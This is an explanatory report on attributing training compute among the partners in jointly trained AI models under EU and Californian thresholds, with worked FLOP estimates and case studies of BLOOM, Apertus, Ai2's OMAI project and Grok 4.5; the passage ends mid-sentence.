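# Attributing the compute of jointly trained AI models

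## What is a joint training run, and what has to be assigned?

In a joint training run, two or more legally separate parties together fund, supply or carry out the training of a single AI model. One organisation may pay, another may own the computer chips, and a third may write the code and look after the machines during the months of training. One example is BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022.

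Since 2023, governments have based legal duties on the amount of computation that goes into a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first such rule came with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office. The European Union and California have since passed similar laws that still apply. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain that computation appeals to regulators because it rises with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before they start, and outsiders such as chip owners can check it. Because computation is expensive, a rule based on it also spares small developers. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

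When several companies train a model together, someone has to decide whose computation it was, a question that doesn't arise when one company trains a model alone. The decision can determine which of them faces stricter checks as a customer or a developer.

### Training, weights and FLOP

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. During training, the computer feeds the model data, usually text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and longest stage, pre-training, repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on selected material. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights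 can run the model, copy it or alter it.

The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens the total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

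Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an NVIDIA chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and the chips, or the money for them, often come from someone other than the people who know how to train a model.

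### Two ways to estimate the compute

Developers do not count operations one by one. They use one of two formulas, and the first needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, P includes only the active ones.

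The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain worked examples based on real models, without their names. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A much smaller model in the same list, with 600 million parameters, has a higher estimate, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The formula is crude but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find that the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation.

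The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The Commission's example is a language model that took 370,000 GPU hours, a GPU hour being one chip running for one hour. The chips were NVIDIA H100s, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of one half:

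370,000 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10²³. Neither formula is exact. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the information is guessed.

In a joint run, the choice of formula also affects who can calculate the compute. The model's developers know how many parameters it has and how many tokens it was trained on, and may regard both numbers as trade secrets. The owner of the chips knows how many ran and for how long, though perhaps not how efficiently. If two partners each contribute a cluster, the hardware formula gives a figure for each cluster, and the two add up to the total. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives a single figure for the whole model, which doesn't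 show how much of the work each partner's chips did.

Definitions of training compute differ in what they include. The EU counts cumulative training compute, which covers pre-training, fine-tuning and some generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The Commission excludes compute used for publicly available synthetic data, safety tests and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would go further than the Commission and include the training of any "teacher" model from whose outputs the new model learns. In a joint run, the definition can determine whether a partner has contributed any compute at all. For example, a company that only generates private synthetic data for the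 project adds to the EU total without training the new model itself.

### The six roles

A company that trains a model in its own data centre and sells access to it does everything itself. A joint run can split the work among as many as six parties:

- The **funder** pays for the run, whether by a grant, an investment or the purchase of chip time.
- The **owner of the chips** may be a cloud company, a public supercomputing centre or one of the partners.
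- The **account holder** is the customer in the cloud operator's records. The operator may know nothing of the other partners.
- The **training team** chooses the data and the architecture, writes the code, and starts and supervises the run.
- The **holder of the weights** keeps the finished model and decides who else may have a copy.
- The **releasing party** offers the model to the public or to customers under its own name.

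One party often fills two or three of these roles, and two parties can share one, as when both partners keep a copy of the weights. The compute could be attributed to any of the six. The funder bought it, the owner's machines performed it, and the account holder's name is on the invoice. The training team decided how to use it, and the last two parties on the list control the resulting model.

### The thresholds now in use

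The lowest of the three compute figures that matter here is 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is "general-purpose" under the EU AI Act. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The provider is broadly the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

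The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

The American figure, 10²⁶, is ten times higher and comes from state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the first of these statutes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, provides for the reporting of critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

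The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for AI systems other than general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models still apply as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on those rules may no longer be the most recent, since Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new guidance on general-purpose models among this year's developments.

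### Model thresholds and party thresholds

All three figures are model thresholds, which means they apply to the total compute behind one model, whoever supplied it. Suppose two companies train a model together and each supplies 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each has stayed below 10²⁵, but the model has used 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk applies to it. To reach that result, the companies have to add their figures together, so each must be willing to share its records, but nobody needs to divide the compute between them. After that, the only remaining legal step is to assign the duties to a party.

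SB 53 and similar American state laws place duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure therefore describes the model, although the term can sound like it refers to a company that has used a great deal of compute. Who counts as the person who trained the model is a separate question, and it is hard to answer when there are several candidates.

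A party threshold applies to the compute that one developer or customer has used, possibly over many models. The simplest example is a cloud operator with customer tiers, which asks for more proof of identity and a fuller background check as a customer uses more compute. Erben and colleagues discuss a similar legal duty that would require cloud companies to identify anyone with access to compute above a set amount, much as anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers. They add that it is unclear whether the EU AI Act provides the legal authority to impose this duty. Casper and colleagues mention a different reason for looking at the developer: two models may differ by only a little fine-tuning, and policymakers may prefer to regulate a developer, or a whole family of models, rather than repeat the same requirements for each model.

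A party threshold cannot be applied using only the run's total compute. Suppose the same two companies are customers of a cloud operator that reserves its strictest checks for customers credited with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their joint run exceeds that threshold, although each company's own contribution is below it. The operator cannot place either company in a tier until it has a rule for assigning the compute.

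A few rules based on computing power avoid the problem because they don't depend on training. Heim and Koessler note that Executive Order 14110 also required reporting of computing clusters above a certain speed. This requirement applied based on possession of the machines, regardless of what anyone ran on them.

### Four rules for assigning the compute

The table applies the four main candidates to the example above, in which partners A and B each supply 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the added assumption that only A holds the weights.

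| Rule | Definition | Assigned to A | Assigned to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole count | Each partner is treated as having used all of the run's compute. | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Pro rata count | Each partner is treated as having used only its share. | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Control rule | All the compute goes to the party that controls the weights. | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| Single-developer rule | The partners are treated as one developer, and the compute counts once, toward the partnership. | 1.2 × 10²⁵, to A and B jointly | (the same joint entry) |

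Under the hypothetical 10²⁵ tier, the strictest checks would fall on both companies, neither, A alone, or the partnership as a single customer, depending on how the compute is attributed.

Researchers have written very little about this choice. Casper and colleagues (2025) knew of only two earlier sets of public guidelines for counting compute: an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, and a draft of the Commission's guidelines. Most of the debate, including their own paper, concerns which operations to count. They address whose operations they are only in a definition and a footnote. The definition allows a developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership, which is the single-developer rule, so that partners cannot formally collaborate on one model and still count as separate developers. The footnote leaves the details to future standards,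 which will have to deal with collaborative projects, including crowdsourced ones and federated ones, where participants train on their own machines and pool the results. The Commission's final guidelines include one example about a consortium, but it covers who the provider is and does not divide the compute among the members.

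## Who supplied what in BLOOM and other publicly funded runs?

BLOOM is a good first test of the four rules because its developers published detailed records of who took part and how much computing they used. It is an old model with 176 billion parameters, and it handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Two later projects, the Swiss model Apertus (2025) and an American programme at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also relied on public support.

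### BigScience and its partners

BLOOM came out of BigScience, a research project that ran from May 2021 to May 2022. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models for download. GENCI, a French public body, owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, operates it.

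The project grew quickly. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered, hundreds of whom contributed directly to something the project released. They worked in 30 groups on subjects ranging from data and architecture to law and ethics.

BigScience's legal status is harder to establish. According to BigScience's *Short history*, its founders made it a research workshop, a format they considered inclusive and flexible, once it had more than 200 participants. BigScience's *Organization* describes several committees and names Wolf as general chair, but mentions no company, association or foundation behind them. Other labels don't settle its legal status. BigScience's Hugging Face account is marked "non-profit", a GENCI press release quotes someone praising a "public-private partnership", and the copyright line in the journal version of the paper,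 *BLOOM* (2024), names "BigScience Workshop".

None of this shows that BigScience had legal personality, the capacity to own property, sign contracts and bear legal duties in its own name. The practical evidence suggests that it did not. Hugging Face was the entity that applied for the project's time on the supercomputer, according to BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage*.

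Companies also contributed software and people. The team trained BLOOM with Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines NVIDIA's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed to spread training over hundreds of chips. Le Scao and colleagues list Mohammad Shoeybi and Jeff Rasley, each first author on the paper cited for one of the two programs, among the project's engineers. The same list includes Requena and Lavallée, so the training team also had people from the bodies that owned and ran the machine. This labour isn't measured in FLOP, and if the partners divided BLOOM's compute according to who supplied the chips, the people who wrote and ran the code would get none of it.

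### Supercomputer time as a contribution

In February 2021 the group applied for 5 million hours on Jean Zay, and GENCI granted it computer time rather than money. GENCI was both the funder and the owner of the chips, since the grant was for time on its own machine.

BigScience told its participants that the grant allowed only named individuals to use the machine, and only from a fixed IP address in France. Each first had to pass a French government background check, which could take months and could not be appealed. Experiments had to stay within the scope of the original application unless the supercomputer's administrators approved an extension. A committee of people connected with the machine could veto, by a two-thirds majority, decisions about how the project used it and what data went onto it.

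So the owner of the chips knew a good deal about who was using them and why, and had some power over the run. An ordinary account in one company's name might reveal much less. But the checks were on people, and did not require anyone to work out how much of the computing belonged to Hugging Face, a university or another partner.

The number of hours also depends on which runs one counts. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) report in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* that all of BigScience's experiments on Jean Zay used 3.46 million GPU hours, of which the final training run used only 1.08 million. Much of the rest went into smaller models, including one with 104 billion parameters that took 23% of the electricity used by the project's computing. Le Scao and colleagues report that their early experiments at this size, on older chips, became unstable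 and never recovered.

The compute grant would count differently toward model thresholds and party thresholds. The Commission leaves failed experiments out of a model's total, so BLOOM's figure would exclude the part of the grant spent on them. An operator that counted everything a customer ran would include that part and attribute it to Hugging Face, the customer on file.

BigScience participants could run small experiments on their own servers or with credits from a cloud company, and the project proposed a spreadsheet to track each experiment, where it ran and who ran it. Dividing the compute among the partners would require a record like this, because the supercomputer's logs would not include work done elsewhere.

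### BLOOM's compute, calculated both ways

Le Scao and colleagues give the exact number of parameters as 176.247 billion and the amount of training data as 366 billion tokens. The short formula then gives:

6 × (176.247 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The training team had planned to use about 341 billion tokens, but it added 25 billion more during the run after other researchers published new findings on how much data a large model needs. The extra tokens accounted for about 7% of the final compute. The team later fine-tuned the model on another 13 billion tokens to produce BLOOMZ, which added roughly 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.6%. The fine-tuning would count toward BLOOMZ's cumulative training compute under the EU's definition.

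For the second formula, Le Scao and colleagues and Luccioni and colleagues report the same input, 1,082,990 GPU hours. The team used 384 NVIDIA A100 chips. In its fastest configuration each chip performed 156 trillion operations per second, exactly half of the theoretical peak:

1,082,990 × 3,600 seconds × (156 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP

BigScience (2022) reported a slightly lower speed during the run, about 150 trillion operations per second, which lowers the result to 5.8 × 10²³. At either speed, the hardware formula gives a figure at least 50% higher than the short formula does. This exceeds the 30% margin the Commission allows, even though the inputs come from the developers themselves.

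The most likely reason is that the chips did some of the work twice. When a model makes a prediction, it produces intermediate results called activations, and the computer needs them again to work out how to correct the weights. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory. Many developers therefore throw most of them away and recompute them when needed, which means repeating the prediction step. That adds about two operations per parameter for each token, and the factor of six becomes eight:

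8 × (176.247 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP

If the BLOOM team worked this way, recomputation explains around three-fifths of the gap. The short formula counts only the operations the training needed, while the hardware formula also counts the repeated ones.

Restarts explain a little more. The run lasted 118 days, which makes about 1.09 million GPU hours on 384 chips. This is almost exactly the reported total, so the total evidently includes most of the time when the chips stood idle. Le Scao and colleagues report one or two chip failures a week, and they saved the model every three hours. Even two failures a week, with three hours lost each time, would add only about four days of repeated work. A software bug and a shortage of disk space also caused stoppages of five to ten hours. But at 150 trillion operations per second each, the chips would have needed only about 104 days for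 the calculation with the factor of eight, so failures alone don't explain the two-week difference. The rest probably comes from periods when the run was slower than its quoted speed, and from operations that the short formula leaves out, such as comparing the tokens in a text with one another.

Someone who had only the machine's records could get a much worse estimate. Luccioni and colleagues observed that "GPU utilization" was close to 100% during training. That term normally means the fraction of time a chip is busy, but the hardware formula needs the fraction of its top speed that the chip reaches. A chip owner who put 100% into the formula by mistake would get 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the result of the short formula. Jean Zay also kept 32 spare chips in case others failed. An estimate based on a bill for reserved capacity would include these, which would add another 8%.

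These differences have no legal importance for BLOOM, because every estimate is above 10²³ FLOP and far below 10²⁵. For a model close to a threshold, an error of this size could change which side it falls on.

### Who controls BLOOM, and the six roles

BigScience released the weights through its Hugging Face account. Anyone can download the 329 gigabytes of files under the project's Responsible AI License, which sets conditions on how people may use the model. Hugging Face stores the files and could remove them from its site, but it couldn't recall copies that others have already made.

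| Role | Who filled it in BLOOM | Shared or unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | GENCI, through its grant of computer time, with support from CNRS and the French research ministry | Shared |
| Owner of the chips | GENCI, with IDRIS as operator | Clear |
| Account holder | Hugging Face as the applicant | Clear, but only vetted individuals had access |
| Training team | BigScience participants, including people from Hugging Face, GENCI and IDRIS | Shared |
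| Holder of the weights | BigScience, on Hugging Face's site; the public also has copies | Shared; BigScience apparently lacked legal personality |
| Releasing party | BigScience | Apparently a body without legal personality |

BigScience appears in the three roles closest to the finished model but is the partner least able to carry a legal duty, which would make it hard to identify the provider under the EU AI Act. Hugging Face is the obvious substitute, since it made the application and hosts the files, and GENCI (2022) described it as the orchestrator of the working groups. But coordinating a project does not make Hugging Face the owner of the result, and it released BLOOM under BigScience's name.

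### Apertus

Three Swiss institutions developed Apertus. EPFL and ETH Zurich are the country's two federal institutes of technology, and CSCS is the national supercomputing centre. They released the model in September 2025 and, like BigScience, let anyone download the weights. The news item *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model* gives two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and 15 trillion training tokens. For the larger one, the short formula gives:

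6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 16 times the figure for BLOOM and nearly two-thirds of 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model comes to about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Both inputs are round numbers, so the results are approximate.

These figures can't be confirmed from the published GPU hours, which cover more than Apertus. The Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom (2025) reported that CSCS had contributed over 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and to research on other models for particular fields. The ETH Board also provided funding, and Swisscom was the most important of several outside partners.

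The allocation of 10 million hours would amount to between 7 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if each chip had the top speed of the H100 in the Commission's example and reached between 20% and 60% of it, the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. The whole grant could therefore exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the short formula puts the largest model below that. If a supercomputing centre credited a project with its entire allocation, it would be measuring the computing the project received rather than the training compute of any one model.

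The contributions of EPFL and ETH Zurich are hard to separate. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists three leads, two from EPFL and one from ETH Zurich. Some members of the core team belong to both, and CSCS staff are among the advisers. Swisscom helped pay for the work and was one of the first companies to deploy the model, but it is not among the ten affiliations on the title page. EPFL and ETH Zurich also belong to the ETH Domain, a group of Swiss federal institutions that the ETH Board supervises, so one could see them as two partners or as two parts of a larger public organisation that also funded the run.

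It is also unclear who released the model. In *Apertus* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin evaluated the model's public training summary under the EU AI Act and identified the provider as the "Swiss AI Initiative". The evaluators used the same label for Apertus 1.5, a new version from July 2026. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* instead states that EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released the model, which they developed within the Swiss AI Initiative. In this account, the Initiative is a programme backed by the three institutions.

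The evaluators' label is only indirect evidence of who accepts the legal duties. If the Initiative is just a shared name, at least one of the institutions must be legally responsible for the model, and the label doesn't show which.

| Role | Who filled it in Apertus | Shared or unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | CSCS in GPU hours; the ETH Board, Swisscom and other partners | Shared |
| Owner of the chips | CSCS | Clear |
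| Account holder | Probably one or both of the institutes | Unclear |
| Training team | EPFL and ETH Zurich, with advice from CSCS | Shared |
| Holder of the weights | The "swiss-ai" account on Hugging Face; the public also has copies | Unclear which institution controls the account |
| Releasing party | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, or the Swiss AI Initiative | Shared; the Initiative's legal personality is unclear |

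### The American award to Ai2

No published price shows what each partner paid for BLOOM or Apertus, but the funding split is public for an American project led by Ai2. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, announced that it would give the project $75 million and that the chip maker NVIDIA would add $77 million. The government's share of the $152 million total is therefore 49%, and NVIDIA's is 51%. Ai2 (2025) names Noah A. Smith, one of its senior researchers, as the principal investigator.

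The project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), is due to last five years. It pays for both a series of models for scientists and the machines to train them on. Ai2 announced in *Open by design* (May 2026) that systems built on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips had started operating for the project.

The split of costs is a doubtful basis for a pro rata count because it measures dollars, not operations. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a notice on a website for researchers, describes NVIDIA's part as "technology, resources, and expertise". If that is right, the $77 million is at least partly a valuation of NVIDIA's own products and staff time, and staff time adds no operations to the count. A different valuation would change the company's share of the costs but not the number of operations in the training.

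Attributing compute by funding would give an even odder result for Ai2. All of the compute would be split between NSF and NVIDIA, and none would be attributed to Ai2, which leads the project and develops the models.

One also can't simply add up the compute of the project's machines and assign it to the project's models. The project's page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, lists a model called MolmoPoint in its news for March 2026, two months before Ai2 announced that the new systems were running, so Ai2 may well have trained it on other chips. The award also has no single compute total to compare with those of BLOOM and Apertus, since the $152 million covers several years of work rather than one run, and each model would need its own calculation.

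Control over the results is simpler. According to the technology analyst Jon Peddie, Ai2 is to release the models with their complete weights and training data. Ai2 holds the weights until the release, after which anyone can have a copy.

| Role | Who fills it in the Ai2 project | Shared or unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | NSF ($75 million) and NVIDIA ($77 million) | Shared |
| Owner of the chips | Ai2 builds the infrastructure, with NVIDIA's systems | Unclear who owns the machines |
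| Account holder | Probably Ai2, if the machines have accounts at all | Unclear |
| Training team | Ai2 | Clear who leads it |
| Holder of the weights | Ai2, and the public after release | Shared after release |
| Releasing party | Ai2 | Clear |

Every organisation with a role in OMAI has legal personality. The two funders are a government agency and a company, and Ai2 is an established research institute that releases models under its own name. A regulator would find it easier to identify who is accountable for an OMAI model than for BLOOM, although more organisations funded the work than carried it out.

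## Who supplies what when companies train a model together?

Companies that train a model together usually publish less about it than BigScience did, and their relationship can change before the model comes out. Both problems arise with Grok 4.5, a language model that SpaceXAI and Cursor released on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes an AI coding tool. The two had separate owners when they began training together, but SpaceX now owns both.

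### From partnership to purchase

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering. SpaceX and xAI were therefore already one group when Cursor became a partner.

In April SpaceX announced an agreement with Cursor under which it could either buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' work together (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). Cursor said that a shortage of compute had held back its training and that it would now use Colossus, xAI's computing infrastructure.

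Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* made the joint run public the following month. The post was mainly about Composer 2.5, which Cursor had built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it also said that Cursor and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch on Colossus 2. Cursor didn't name the larger model, but it was almost certainly Grok 4.5. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted SpaceX saying that SpaceXAI had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months and would soon release it in Cursor and in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool. Grok 4.5 came out in both about three weeks later.

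SpaceX announced on 16 June that it was exercising its option to buy Cursor, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. The parties expected the purchase to close in the third quarter, subject to certain conditions.

Press accounts from the time of the launch disagree about who owned Cursor. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* calls the model SpaceXAI's first release since "acquiring" Cursor. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Cursor as a unit of SpaceXAI but also reports that the deal had not closed. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) says SpaceX was still choosing between its two options, although SpaceX had announced its choice three weeks earlier. The Information correctly called Cursor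 a "soon-to-be subsidiary", and Constantin (2026) correctly wrote in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that SpaceX "will buy" the company.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* both cite a regulatory filing for the completion. The date also fits SiliconANGLE (2026), which described the deal as pending on 4 August, and Cursor's confirmation of the completion, which mentioned that Grok 4.6 had come out on Wednesday (12 August). Grok 4.5 therefore went on sale 37 days before SpaceX owned Cursor.

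### What each company contributed

SpaceXAI supplied the chips. Engadget and Constellation Research report that the training used tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300s, which are newer than the A100s and H100s in the earlier examples. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor suggests in its account that Cursor supplied machines of its own, which is unsurprising because Cursor had just complained of a shortage.

Both companies supplied data, but they describe Cursor's part differently. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how programmers and AI agents work with code. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) mentions Cursor's data only in a footnote, as "supplemental training" to improve the model's coding. Its main text describes pre-training on public data, data SpaceXAI generated and data it had acquired the rights to use.

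A third document, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is required by EU law. It puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest band on the form, and mentions Cursor's data only as part of the later fine-tuning that produced Grok 4.6. These accounts may be compatible, since a few trillion tokens could be a supplement to a much larger total. But an outsider can't tell from them whether Cursor supplied a twentieth of the text or a third.

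The companies' methods are even harder to separate. The companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Cursor reports that engineers specified problems and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the practice environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. Cursor writes "we" throughout, which could mean its own staff or both companies' staff. The teams had also begun to mix before the partnership, when two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders left for xAI in February, according to The American Bazaar.

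The agents that built the environments also used compute. Some of that compute could count toward the EU's cumulative total if the Commission regarded the agents' output as private synthetic data. It would then matter whose chips the agents ran on, which Cursor doesn't specify. SpaceXAI also used its earlier model Grok 4.3 to generate synthetic data, so there may be two sources of extra compute to add to the main run.

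Both companies sell the finished model. SpaceXAI offers it through Grok Build, its own API, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several outside services, and lists Cursor as another channel. Cursor includes the model in its subscriptions and counts it among its "first-party" models. Cursor also publishes its own price list, but its base price is the same as SpaceXAI's, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

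Cursor doesn't need a copy of the weights to sell access to the model. It could run the model itself or pass its customers' requests to SpaceXAI's servers, and its announcement doesn't specify which. The model card makes use of the model subject to SpaceXAI's policies, which suggests that SpaceXAI controls it. SpaceXAI's EU summary also names SpacexAI LLC as the only legal provider in Europe, but it is dated 12 August, two days before Cursor joined the group.

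| Role | Who filled it in Grok 4.5 | Shared or unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | SpaceX, at least in part | Unclear whether Cursor paid for any chip time |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceX, through SpaceXAI | Clear |
| Account holder | Cursor, if it rented the chips; otherwise perhaps nobody | Unclear |
| Training team | SpaceXAI and Cursor | Shared |
| Holder of the weights | SpaceXAI, and possibly Cursor | Unclear |
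| Releasing party | SpaceXAI and Cursor; SpaceXAI alone as provider in the EU | Shared |

The first and third rows are uncertain because money may have moved in both directions. The American Bazaar relays a report from the week before the partnership that xAI would rent Cursor tens of thousands of chips to train its latest model, in which case Cursor would have been paying xAI. Under the April agreement, SpaceX might have ended up paying Cursor $10 billion. The two companies behind Grok 4.5 are well defined, but there is almost no public record of how they divided the work. BLOOM's chip time, applicant and funder are all on record, though the organisation that released it apparently had no legal personality.

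### How large was the run?

Neither company's account of the training gives a figure in FLOP or the inputs for the two formulas, so anyone outside the companies who estimates the compute has to guess some of those inputs.

Cursor wrote in May that the larger model would use "10x more total compute". It presumably meant ten times as much as Composer 2.5, but it gave no compute figure for either model. "Total" is also ambiguous, because Composer 2.5 started from Moonshot's finished model and Cursor may or may not have included the compute Moonshot used to train that model.

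Some rough arithmetic still helps to place Grok 4.5 against the thresholds. Suppose the run used only 20,000 chips for 30 days, at the speed of the older H100 and with a utilisation of 20%, the bottom of the usual range:

20,000 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.2 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These assumptions are cautious, because a GB300 is much faster than an H100 and SpaceX mentioned a few months of joint training. Grok 4.5 therefore very probably exceeded the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It may also have exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶, but this is less certain. A run would reach that threshold in a little over three weeks on 50,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100 and running at 40% utilisation. The smaller cluster in the first calculation would take nearly ten months.

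The size of the data centre is a poor substitute for these missing numbers. Cursor says Colossus 2 has the equivalent of a million H100s, which would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. But SpaceXAI doesn't have all of that capacity to itself. Axios reports it trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it leases to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

### Why the closing date matters

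All the training behind the July release took place while Cursor was a separately owned company. If the launch had been delayed by six weeks, the two firms would have been independent when the run started and part of one group when it ended, with the same chips, code and engineers throughout. The companies' wording doesn't show when the ownership changed, because Cursor also describes Grok 4.7, a later and larger model, as one it trained "jointly with SpaceXAI".

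A change of ownership can determine whether a company crosses a party threshold, but it has little effect on a model threshold, because the model's total stays the same. In the earlier example of partners A and B, a pro rata count keeps both companies below the cloud operator's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If A then buys B and the operator treats them as one customer, the group has 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the threshold without using any more compute. An operator that checked ownership only when it opened the two accounts would miss this.

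The whole count, by contrast, can overstate compute after the purchase. It credits each company with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP beforehand, so adding the two records would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what the run used. To correct this, the operator would have to recognise that both entries refer to the same run and delete one.

So a rule for joint runs has to set a date for deciding which companies belong to which group, such as the start of training, the release of the model or the day of the check. Company accounts have conventions for this. SpaceX restated its past results to include xAI from before the merger, because the same owner already controlled both companies. When a company buys an independent business, American accounting rules normally include the results only from the date of purchase. If compute records followed that rule for purchases, SpaceX would not take on Cursor's share of Grok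 4.5 after buying Cursor. That would be odd for a safety check, because the group now has everything both partners learned from the run, though it may be sensible for financial results.

Ownership can also be too narrow a test. From April, SpaceX had the right to buy Cursor at a fixed price, and in June it committed to doing so. A rule based only on completed purchases would have treated them as unrelated companies until 13 August, by which time they had released two models together.

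### Two firms, one model

Partners can also develop a model together with no plan to merge. In October 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model whose name combines NVIDIA's Megatron and Microsoft's Turing projects. Engineers from both firms built it, using the combination of NVIDIA's and Microsoft's software that the BLOOM team later adopted. The firms reported 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, so the short formula gives:

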